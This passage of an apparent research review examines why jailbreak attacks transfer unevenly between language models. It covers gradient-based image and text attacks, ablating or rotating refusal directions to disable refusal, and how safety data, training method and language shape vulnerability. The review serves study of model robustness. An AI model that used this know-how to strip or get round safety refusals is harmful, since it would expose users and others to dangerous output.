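Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also compared image and text attacks. They optimised both on a 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model and tried them on a LLaVA model, which complied with 8.8 per cent of 80 harmful requests when not attacked. The images raised this to 10 per cent, one more request. The three text attacks transferred unevenly. The best raised compliance to 41.3 per cent, but another lowered it to 7.5 per cent.

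On a larger Chameleon model, the images never worked and text had a success rate of only 6.3 per cent, so that model may simply have been hard to break. Chameleon also lacks the usual kind of projector, since it converts images into discrete tokens. The 2025 paper suggests that image representations differ between Chameleon models too, but doesn't test this.

### Are images really a coordinate problem?

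*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* explains the contrast by how each kind of input enters the model. Text arrives through a shared set of tokens, while each model's projector maps images in its own way, so an image attack behaves like a representation-space attack. This is a reasonable account of where transfer fails, but it doesn't follow from the proof alone. If two models gave the same output for every image, the same images would break both, whatever their internal coordinates.

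The models must therefore respond differently to the attack images. This is plausible because training pushes separate projectors to respond similarly to photographs, but does little to make them respond similarly to the odd patterns an optimiser adds. Vision encoders can also differ. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) shows two encoders that rely on different regions of the same picture, so changing a region that matters to one may hardly affect the other.

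Overfitting is another possible explanation for failed transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an optimiser can choose among roughly 10^2,000,000 images but only about 10^100 suffixes. This would explain why breaking eight models at once took no longer than breaking one, since a search with so many options can find an image that exploits accidental features of all eight. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, also blame overfitting, and they report that attacks designed to avoid it do transfer. Mismatched projectors therefore hinder image attacks but don't always stop them. The two explanations are compatible, because an unconstrained search can overfit by exploiting the details of one projector.

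### What different text failures require

Continuous prompts are the clearest example of attacks that fail to transfer between models because their internal coordinates differ. Coordinates also help explain why image attacks rarely transfer between models that respond differently because they have separate projectors. But coordinates can't explain the differences in the retraining study, where every model received the same text. If two runs on the same data had differed only by a rotation, the corrected correlation between their vulnerability profiles would have been 1, apart from small estimation errors. Chang and colleagues measured 0.811, so the models must assign different probabilities to answers after the same prompt.

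Any two models that give the same probabilities for every text fail on the same texts, however their activations are related. This holds even if they split text into tokens differently, as models from different families often do, because tokenisation is part of the function from text to answer. It also holds whether or not rotation realistically describes how training runs differ.

Even small differences between the functions can make failures differ. In the example, suppose that B's score can differ from A's by up to 1. The reworded request, which scores 5 on A, scores at least 4 on B, so it breaks both. A weaker rewording that scores 0.5 on A could score anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5 on B, so B might refuse it. Two models could behave almost identically on most text and still respond differently to many borderline jailbreaks. That fits the retraining study, where complete reversals between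 runs on the same data were very rare.

Small functional differences are also consistent with Angell and colleagues' finding that text transfer is linked to similar representations. Rotating a model's representations doesn't affect the similarity score they used, so a low score reflects a real difference in how two models arrange text internally. The angle between two models' refusal directions is harder to interpret because rotating one model's internal coordinates can produce any angle without changing its answers.

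## Do separately trained models build the same refusal mechanism?

Two models can use different coordinates, so the angle between their refusal directions is little evidence of whether they share a mechanism. Chang and colleagues therefore tested whether one run's refusal direction works in another run after a change of coordinates. They used twelve models with a billion parameters each, built from three pretraining runs of the same data recipe, with four post-training orders for each run.

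### What each model depends on

For each model, the team computed candidate refusal directions from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions and chose the one whose ablation best suppressed refusal. They preferred candidates with few side effects but had to drop that condition for five models.

Before ablation, the twelve models failed to refuse 22 to 30 per cent of plain harmful requests. Afterwards, they failed to refuse 80 to 98 per cent. Ablating a random direction in three models changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Almost all the answers remained coherent, so general damage to the models does not explain the drop in refusals.

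The best layer and token for removing refusal differed between models. When the team used the same layer and token for all twelve models, the failure rate at least doubled in only ten. It rose about twofold in the four models from one pretraining run and more than threefold in the eight from the other two runs. The best place to remove refusal therefore seems to depend partly on the pretraining run.

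### Rotating a direction from one run into another

At the fixed location, the refusal directions of same-run pairs had an average cosine of 0.947. For same-data pairs the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. The directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, as we would expect if each run had its own arbitrary coordinates.

To translate between coordinates, the team gave both models another 512 instructions, half of them harmful, and paired their activations at the same token of the same instruction. If aᵢ is an activation in the donor model and bᵢ is its partner in the target model, the best rotation R minimises the total squared distance:

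Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 2) in the donor, and (0, 1) and (−2, 0) in the target. A rotation of 90 degrees matches both pairs exactly. It turns a donor refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6), which we can ablate in the target. The calculation doesn't use the target's refusal direction. A rotation preserves every length and angle, whereas a more flexible map could stretch and reshape the donor's activations until almost any direction landed near the target's refusal direction.

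As a control, the team fitted a rotation to pairs of activations from the two models processing different instructions. If this rotation had worked too, success would not have depended on matching how the two models represent the same text.

The table gives the effect of each ablation as a fraction of the effect of removing the target's own direction. For example, one model failed to refuse 23 per cent of plain harmful requests before ablation. Removing its own direction raised the rate to 95 per cent, and removing another run's rotated direction raised it to about 80 per cent, which is 0.787 of the first increase.

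| Direction removed from the target | Average relative effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| From another model of the same run, copied directly | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From a different run, copied directly | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From a different run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From a different run, rotated using mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

Values above 1 mean that the other direction removed more refusals than the target's own. The team decided in advance that a rotated direction needed a relative effect of at least 0.5 and had to beat the mismatched control by at least 0.3. Eleven of the twelve models met this standard. When the team rescaled each dimension before fitting the rotation, the failing model's result rose from 0.427 to 1.050, but a different model then failed.

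The same ordering appeared on jailbreak prompts. Removing the model's own direction raised average vulnerability from 0.489 to 0.963, and removing the rotated one raised it to 0.938. The mismatched control raised it only to 0.538.

### Is it the same direction?

Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a working refusal direction between runs, but they don't claim that the rotated direction is the target's own. Their main reason is that a closer match didn't produce a larger effect. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to any of the target's candidates had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had relative effects of 0.59 to 0.79.

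Poorly matched directions may have produced strong results because of a ceiling effect. If removing half of the refusal signal is enough to make a model answer nearly everything, a perfect match can't do much better. But this can't explain the weaker results from well-matched directions, because the targets' own directions raised failure rates to about 95 per cent or more. Each model may also have several directions that control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in larger models, and the rotated direction may sometimes correspond to a different one.

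The rotation also depends heavily on the chat template. About half of the paired activations came from template tokens, which are identical in every prompt. When the team left these out, the cosine between the rotated direction and the refusal directions of one run's models fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. The refusal directions themselves come from template tokens, so this dependence isn't necessarily an error, but it means the rotation aligns the models' activations at those tokens better than their representations of text in general.

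### From the refusal signal to particular failures

If models from different training runs all depend on a comparable refusal direction, they could still fail on different prompts because the same prompt can project differently onto each model's direction. A story prompt might fall far along the refusal direction in one model but near the harmless prompts in another. We can compare these projections without rotating one model's activations to align with another's, because each projection uses that model's own direction.

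At the fixed location, layer 11 of 16 (counting from zero), the projections agreed much less between runs than within them. Corrected correlations averaged 0.93 to 0.98 for same-run pairs, depending on the run, and 0.42 to 0.67 for same-data pairs. The difference between the two kinds of pair was 0.401, more than twice the difference in their failures. The team had predicted it would be smaller.

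A large difference in two models' projections matters for jailbreaks only if their failures differ too. For each prompt, the team subtracted one model's projection from the other's, did the same for their vulnerabilities, and correlated the differences across prompts. They reversed the sign, so a positive result means the model with the stronger refusal signal on a prompt tends to be the one that refuses it.

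They first searched every layer and token position in the original twelve models and found the strongest correlation at the last prompt token in the late layers. They chose layer 13 before testing 72 same-data pairs from the other 24 data recipes. The correlation there was 0.575, compared with 0.306 at the earlier location, and it was at least 0.5 in 21 of the 24 recipes. Squaring 0.575 gives 0.33, so the difference in projection predicts about a third of the variation in how two runs' failures differ.

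At other locations in the network, projections could differ greatly between runs without any such link. In the original twelve models, the locations with the largest differences between same-run and same-data pairs had links of 0.08 or less. Two runs can therefore represent prompts differently in ways that have little to do with which prompts they refuse.

Layer 13 is close to the output, so its projection might simply reflect an answer the model has already computed. To test this, the team converted the layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities and measured how strongly these favoured refusal words. This score had a link of only 0.349, and the projection's link was still 0.528 after the team controlled for the score. The projection therefore carries information about refusal that the score misses, although the score may not capture everything the model has computed about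 its answer by that layer.

### Transplanting one number per prompt

A correlation can't show that the projection causes the difference in failures, so Chang and colleagues changed the projection directly. They took two models from different runs and, on every prompt, replaced the projection in one (the recipient) with the projection from the other (the donor). To make the projections comparable, they measured each in standard deviations above or below its own model's average.

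Suppose a prompt is 0.4 standard deviations above average in the recipient and 0.3 below average in the donor. The edit moves the recipient's activation down its own refusal direction by 0.7 of its own standard deviations, at the last prompt token and at every token of the answer. Only the donor's value of 0.3 below average is transferred to the recipient, without the donor's refusal direction.

In a preliminary test on one model, the team shifted the projection by the same amount on every prompt, and vulnerability changed smoothly. Average vulnerability was 0.741 when they lowered the projection by two standard deviations, 0.484 with no shift, and 0.214 when they raised it by two. Small shifts hardly changed which prompts were most likely to break the model, so the transplant would need a different value for each prompt to make one model fail like another.

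The team measured success as the share of a distance closed:

share closed = (correlation after − correlation before) ÷ (same-run correlation − correlation before)

In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation between the recipient's vulnerability profile and the donor's from about 0.82 to about 0.90. The same-run correlation, between the recipient's profile and that of another model post-trained from the same base, was 0.984, so the edit closed about half the gap.

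| Projections given to the recipient | Pairs | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's, on the same prompts | 12 | 0.492 |
| From another model of the donor's run | 3 | 0.498 |
| The donor's, assigned to the wrong prompts | 3 | −1.229 |
| The donor's, at the earlier location | 3 | 0.029 |

Values taken from another model in the donor's pretraining run worked as well as the donor's own, so the useful information is specific to that run rather than to a particular post-training order. The first three pairs gave 0.483, and nine more pairs, planned in advance, gave 0.495.

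When the team assigned the donor's values to the wrong prompts, the recipient became less like the donor, and the correlation fell from about 0.82 to about 0.62 (a share of −1.229). The overall spread of the values was the same, so the gain in the main test can't come from the spread alone. It depends on giving each prompt its own value. The size of the drop is less informative, since large changes on random prompts would disrupt almost any pattern of failures.

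Changing one number per prompt thus transfers about half of the difference between two runs' patterns of failure. This is a substantial share for an edit that leaves alone the many other numbers in the model's activations. But the edited models still resembled their unedited versions slightly more than they resembled their donors, with correlations of 0.925 to 0.955 in the first three pairs.

The other half is unexplained. Other refusal directions might account for some of it, or the layers after the edit might respond to the same projection differently in each run. The transplant also doesn't explain why the donor had a higher or lower projection on a prompt. It locates part of the difference near the end of processing, but the cause could lie in any earlier layer.

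The result also comes from a narrow sample. All twelve pairs use the same three pretraining runs of one recipe, and the share closed ranged from 0.395 to 0.622 across pairs. The published interval of 0.469 to 0.515 covers only variation from the choice of prompts, so it understates the uncertainty about other runs.

### Why the harmfulness direction failed as a comparison

To test whether these differences are specific to refusal, the team compared the refusal direction with a harmfulness direction in the same models. They measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The harmfulness results at first seemed to match almost perfectly across separate runs. In 21 of the 25 data recipes, the projections from pairs of models trained on the same data correlated at about 0.99.

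But in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the request's last token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in readings along this direction. Of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction, 84 per cent ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. Two models' readings could therefore match almost perfectly even if the models represented harm in entirely different ways.

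In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5 per cent, and it is unknown what the direction measures. Each of these runs came from a different recipe and agreed poorly with that recipe's other two runs, at 0.13 to 0.18. A researcher who had studied only one of those recipes might have concluded that runs differ greatly in how they represent harm.

Chang and colleagues therefore dropped the comparison. As a check, they subtracted the average projection for each final token, which removes the effect of how a request ends. After this correction, same-data pairs in the 21 recipes agreed about as well on harmfulness (0.74) as on refusal (0.73 to 0.80). These results give no reason to think that refusal varies more between runs than other things a model represents.

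A request's last token also affects the refusal direction, explaining 19 to 57 per cent of the variation in projections onto it at layer 13. But subtracting the token averages from both the projections and the vulnerabilities still left a link of 0.580 between projections and failures, so the last token doesn't explain that link.

### Refusal in other architectures

The models in the retraining study share one design, which could be why a rotation worked between them. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested models with quite different designs. Falcon-Mamba lacks the attention used in transformers, the standard design, and keeps a running internal state that it updates with each token. RWKV-6 also updates a running state, but by a different rule, and Zamba2 combines attention with Mamba layers.

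They took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, rotated it into each of these models and ablated it. The table shows how often a judge labelled the models' answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

| Target and place of ablation | Unaltered | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
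| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is the clearest. Removing that model's own direction gave 41.5 per cent, almost the same as removing the direction taken from Llama. Removing a direction taken from another transformer, Mistral 7B, gave 45.0 per cent.

The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction also made a third of its answers unsafe, so much of the change may come from disturbing the model in any way. The figures also depend on how answers are judged. When the team instead looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer, the figures were 28.3 per cent for the rotated direction and 0.7 per cent for the random one. This check counted many answers as refusals because they opened with an apology, even though they then complied.

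At Zamba2's attention output, the rotated direction had only a small effect, a result Bosco and Srinivasan don't consider decisive. They also tested Codestral-Mamba, a model for writing code. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the model rarely refused anything. Strengthening its refusal direction never produced refusals, even when the change was large enough to break down its output. So two models can both recognise harmful requests without both having a mechanism for refusing them.

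There is no comparable evidence that the rotation works when the target is a transformer. Using it to move Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction into Mistral raised the measured rate of unsafe answers to 92.5 per cent, but only 3 per cent of the answers were coherent, so the team did not count this as evidence. A more flexible linear map gave coherent results for transfers both ways, but it tends to push any direction towards the target's own refusal direction. Even random directions sometimes had a cosine similarity of 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping.

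### How much does a successful rotation prove?

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a successful rotation shows the two models share a representation of refusal, since a rotation can't create a direction that wasn't there. When they fitted a rotation to mismatched prompts, a classifier for harmful requests that had worked perfectly after the correct rotation did worse than chance.

The choice of prompts could still favour a match. Both this study and the retraining study fitted their rotations to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between those two groups may be one of the largest patterns the models share. If so, the best rotation will align it. The refusal direction is also the difference between the averages of two such groups. The refusal directions could therefore match well because both models separate harmful from harmless requests, even if they do so by different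 means.

The mismatched control doesn't rule this out if it pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, because that pairing destroys the same pattern. A stronger test would fit the rotation to ordinary, harmless text and then check whether it still mapped one model's refusal direction onto the other's.

The ablation results stand despite this objection. They show that removing a difference between harmful and harmless requests disables refusal in models with quite different designs. But models that share this broad similarity could still differ greatly in how they handle a particular disguised request. Neither rotation test compares which prompts break the models.

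### What triggers refusal in different model families

Models could also share a final step but base the decision to refuse on different information. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for such differences in four chat models from different developers. The study tested whether refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm or on the broader moral content the models use to judge whether an action is wrong.

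The main test used pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other shifts the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations along certain directions and measured how much of the full shift remained. Some directions came from comparing morally loaded text with neutral text, and one came from comparing harmful with harmless requests.

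| Model | Refusal shift, moral directions | Judgement shift, moral directions | Refusal shift, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo 3, using more moral directions kept increasing the shift in judgement, but the shift in refusal levelled off after three. The single harm direction shifted refusal slightly more than 16 moral directions did, because much of the harm direction lies outside the moral ones. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on something close to harm alone. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions accounted for most of both shifts, and for far more of the refusal shift than the harm direction did.

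Ablation supports this contrast. Removing OLMo 3's refusal direction hardly changed its accuracy on moral judgements (from 0.75 to 0.73). Removing Llama 3.1's refusal direction lowered its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, well outside the range produced by removing random directions.

The results for the other two models are less clear. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral directions accounted for 0.54 of the refusal shift and the harm direction for 0.38, so refusal appears to depend on more than harm. But with only 19 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as judgement does. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the refusal direction is more similar to the harm direction (cosine 0.49) than to the remaining moral content (0.13). The copying test did not include GPT-OSS, so this evidence is only correlational.

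The OLMo 3 result is also limited because it rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the interval for one measure of the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. In a test of harmful intent, the model refused only about 17 per cent of the most serious requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to compare with its internal signals.

Comparing models at the wrong layer can create a false difference between them. At layer 16, removing harmful content from the activations consistently affected the refusal signal in OLMo 3 but not in Llama, so Llama seemed unable to reverse a refusal. The same change did have a consistent effect in Llama's earlier layers, which suggests that whether Llama refuses is determined at an earlier layer. When Reblitz-Richardson compared both models at layer 12, they no longer clearly differed in this respect.

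GPT-OSS can also change its decision while it reasons. The model refused in all seven cases where inserted reasoning described a harmless request as harmful. When the inserted reasoning excused a harmful request, the model complied in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. Yang and colleagues also found that written reasoning can restore or weaken refusal. Reasoning models can therefore fail in a way that depends on more than their activations at the end of the prompt.

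These differences may not be typical of the model families. The study tested only one model from each family, so what looks like a property of Llama models could be an accident of one pretraining run. This is a real possibility because the runs in the retraining study had different refusal projections even with the same data and design. The four chat models also learned to refuse from different examples, which alone could determine whether a model responds to signs of harm or to moral content more broadly.

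## How much do differences in safety data and post-training explain?

Companies train their assistants on different examples of what to refuse, which could explain why the assistants fail on different inputs. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early account of jailbreaks, also attributed much of the problem to safety training. It proposed two ways this training can fail, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

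### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can turn these into competing objectives. For instance, a harmful request can include harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer, which the model would violate by refusing. Its training to follow instructions then pushes it towards answering, and once it has begun to answer, a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text.

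Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from web pages to read an obscure encoding that none of its safety examples use. It can then follow a harmful request written in that encoding because it never learned to refuse such requests.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including control versions, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 25 per cent of the requests when given one set of instructions about wording, but none when the meaning of those instructions was reversed. This supports the idea of a conflict, because the two versions looked much alike and differed mainly in whether they discouraged a refusal.

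The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes partly from comparing GPT-4 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When requests were written in one encoding, GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, 91 per cent were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks.

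### What this predicts about two models

In the simplest version of this account, a jailbreak works if the model can understand it and the safety data don't cover it. Suppose two equally capable models understand the same 100 jailbreaks. Each model's safety data cover 60 of them, and 40 are covered by both. Each model fails on 40, and 20 of these work on both. Half of the jailbreaks that work on one model therefore transfer to the other, and the correlation between the models' failures is 0.17. With identical safety data, both models would fail on the same 40, and the correlation would be 1.

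If a model's gaps come from its safety data, models with different safety data should have different gaps, mainly on the kinds of jailbreak that only one dataset covers, and equally capable models with the same safety data should have the same gaps. The retraining study contradicts the second prediction, since models from different pretraining runs had identical safety data but correlated at only 0.811. Safety data could still explain the gaps if the same examples generalise differently in different runs, but then we couldn't determine a model's gaps from its safety data alone.

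Competing objectives give a weaker reason to expect failures particular to each model. Nearly every assistant learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so nearly all should have some weakness where the two conflict. Which prompts exploit that weakness could still depend on how each developer balances the two objectives.

### Replacing the safety data

Chang and colleagues tested how much the safety data matter by replacing them. Their models had learned to refuse from 110,800 conversations in Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe. Nearly half of these came from the training part of WildJailbreak, whose evaluation part supplied most of the jailbreak prompts used for testing. They replaced the conversations with the same number from five other public datasets, matched the number of refusals of harmful requests, and left the rest of post-training unchanged. They post-trained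 three base models from one data recipe twice each.

By the judge's count, average vulnerability fell from 0.49 with the Tülu data to 0.25 with the replacement data. The team had predicted a rise. Vulnerability also fell in models from two other recipes, from about 0.52 to 0.36 and 0.38. More refusals in the training data can't explain this, because refusals made up 47 per cent of the replacement conversations, compared with 57 per cent of the Tülu ones. Perhaps some of the Tülu examples show the model answering harmless requests inside jailbreak-like wrappers, which could make the wrappers less likely to trigger a refusal. The team didn't test this.

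The pretraining run mattered about as much as before. For the same base models and post-training orders, the gap between same-run and same-data pairs was 0.178 with the replacement data and 0.175 with the Tülu data. The differences between runs are therefore not specific to one safety dataset.

The most direct test of the coverage account compares two models that share a base model but have different safety data. The table gives the corrected correlations between vulnerability profiles for all jailbreak prompts, those from WildJailbreak, and those built from human-written templates.

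| Pretraining run | Safety data | All prompts | WildJailbreak | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Both Tülu | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different | Both Tülu | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same | Both replacement | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Different | Both replacement | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.772 |
| Same | One of each | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different | One of each | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

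Changing the safety data lowered the correlation to 0.558, while changing the pretraining run lowered it only to about 0.8. So in this experiment, safety data had more influence on which prompts made a model fail than the pretraining run did. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

We can use these correlations to estimate how much each factor contributes. As before, we treat a model's profile as a sum of independent parts, so the correlation between two models is the share of the variance due to the parts they have in common. The parts are now a pattern common to all the models and the effects of the safety data, the run, the particular combination of safety data and run, and the post-training order.

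Models that differ in both run and safety data share only the common pattern, which therefore accounts for 47 per cent. Models with the same safety data but different runs correlate at 0.801 on average, so the safety data account for another 33 per cent. The same method gives the remaining figures.

| Part of the profile | All prompts | WildJailbreak | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all the models | 47% | 34% | 68% |
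| Safety data | 33% | 48% | 9% |
| Pretraining run | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Combination of run and safety data | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| Post-training order | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The safety data mostly affected results on the WildJailbreak prompts. This fits the coverage account, because only the Tülu data included training examples from WildJailbreak. On the human-written templates, the training run had a larger effect than the safety data. A tester who knows which safety data a model was trained on could therefore infer a good deal about its failures on the WildJailbreak prompts but little about its failures on the templates.

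The combination of pretraining run and safety data matters about as much as the run alone, so changing the safety examples had partly different effects on different base models. Some effect of the run remained after the change. Compared with the Tülu-trained models from all 75 pretraining runs, each of the 12 models with replacement data was closest to the one from its own run. The margin was small, with an average uncorrected correlation of 0.530 for the model from the same run and 0.501 for the closest model from another run.

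These shares depend on which two safety datasets the team compared. The share for safety data would be smaller with more similar datasets and probably larger with less similar ones. The estimates also come from only three base models.

### The wording of refusals

The answers in the safety data could matter too, not just the requests it covers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied whether the opening words of refusals affect how the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct represents refusal.

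Training on a refusal makes its first token more likely. If r is that token, the loss on it pushes the model's last-layer activation in the direction

w_r − Σ p_k w_k

Here w_k is the vector the network uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal opens with the same word, w_r is the same in every example, so the pushes tend to point the same way. Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason a single direction can control refusal.

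Stable rank measures how widely a set of vectors spreads over different directions. For the opening tokens of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals open with the same token, 16 if they divide evenly among 16 tokens, and 2 if half share one token, however varied the rest are. A few unusual refusals in a dataset would therefore change the stable rank little.

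To test the effect of refusal openings, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens across the refusals. Labunets compared the versions when each first refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Those trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating the averaged refusal direction removed fewer of their refusals.

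Labunets also compared groups of 80 harmful prompts without any retraining. Groups whose refusals had more varied openings again had a higher stable rank, and ablation had a slightly smaller effect on them. This comparison is weaker because the groups may also differ in topic.

The fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence that the form of an answer affects the refusal mechanism, in addition to the choice of requests. But it used one small model that could already refuse, and it measured only resistance to ablating one direction. An intervention on several directions might still work, as it did for Wollschläger and colleagues. It is also unknown whether varied openings change which jailbreaks work.

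### The method of training

Developers can also use the same kind of safety data in different ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning before each answer to explain why the request was safe or harmful, and the third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

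The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and how often it refused 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Result and training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answers to jailbreaks** | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
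| **Refusals of harmless prompts** | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Preference optimisation gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in all three families, which fits the transfer studies, where preference-optimised models resisted suffixes. Models trained this way also refused fewer harmless prompts than models given ordinary fine-tuning, so the lower rate of harmful answers wasn't just the result of refusing more of everything.

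Written reasoning barely helped Llama on WildJailbreak, but it lowered harmful answers from 34.3 to 6.7 per cent on a separate set of 420 prompts, which covered plain requests and six classes of jailbreak. The choice of method can therefore change which classes of attack work, as well as how often attacks work overall.

The comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety, while preference optimisation used a different set of 11,179. The resulting Llama models were also weak, scoring between 28.5 and 35.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25. Some of their apparent safety could come from a limited ability to give harmful answers.

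The internal comparison is more convincing evidence that the training method matters. In all three families, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. If the choice of prompts had mattered most, we would expect the direction from preference optimisation to differ most from the other two. The angles between these directions are also easier to interpret than angles between directions from separate pretraining runs, because the versions of each model started from the same base and probably kept similar internal coordinates.

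Nguyen and colleagues copied activations between a network's runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of the network affect refusal. In the fine-tuned Llama model, one attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, had the largest effect. After preference optimisation, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

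Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal based on attention heads leaves models open to personas and similar attacks. They explain Qwen's weakness to encodings by its reliance on feed-forward blocks. The explanation for personas is plausible for Llama but fits Gemma poorly, because fine-tuned Gemma was also especially weak against personas even though the effects in its network were spread fairly evenly over heads and blocks. The ranking of Gemma's components also changed a lot when the team resampled the prompts. The experiments show that the training method can change the refusal mechanism, but they don't establish which mechanism leads to which failures.

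### Languages as a test of coverage

Safety data and pretraining data both cover some languages better than others, so comparing languages can test for mismatched generalisation within a single model. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 1.9 per cent of the English requests but 82.9 per cent of those in Yoruba. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.4 and 56.6 per cent.

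Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B come from different developers, but all three did worst in Yoruba, then Korean, then Japanese. Their failure rates differed widely. In Korean, 29.2 per cent of requests got past Llama, but only 7.9 per cent got past Gemma. Models trained on different safety data can therefore have similar gaps if their developers neglect the same languages or the models all learn those languages poorly.

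Wang and colleagues also found that refusal directions carried over between languages. Ablating a direction computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts removed most refusals in the other languages. But the models already refused fairly reliably in all of the source languages.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

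| Language of the ablated direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model refused few of them to begin with. Ivanova therefore measured what share of the remaining refusals each ablation removed:

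share removed = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Ablating the English direction raised the Tajik rate by only 7.1 percentage points, but this removed 89 per cent of the remaining refusals. Ablating the Tajik direction removed none of them, and ablating the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests made the model refuse more.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. This is well supported for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, since ablating the Tajik direction removed 30 per cent of English refusals and 63 per cent of Belarusian ones, by the same formula. The weak results may come partly from how Ivanova computed the directions. If a model seldom refuses Tajik requests, there are few refusals from which to estimate a direction. The signals in Bashkir and Tajik also aligned best with English at layers other than the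 one Ivanova used.

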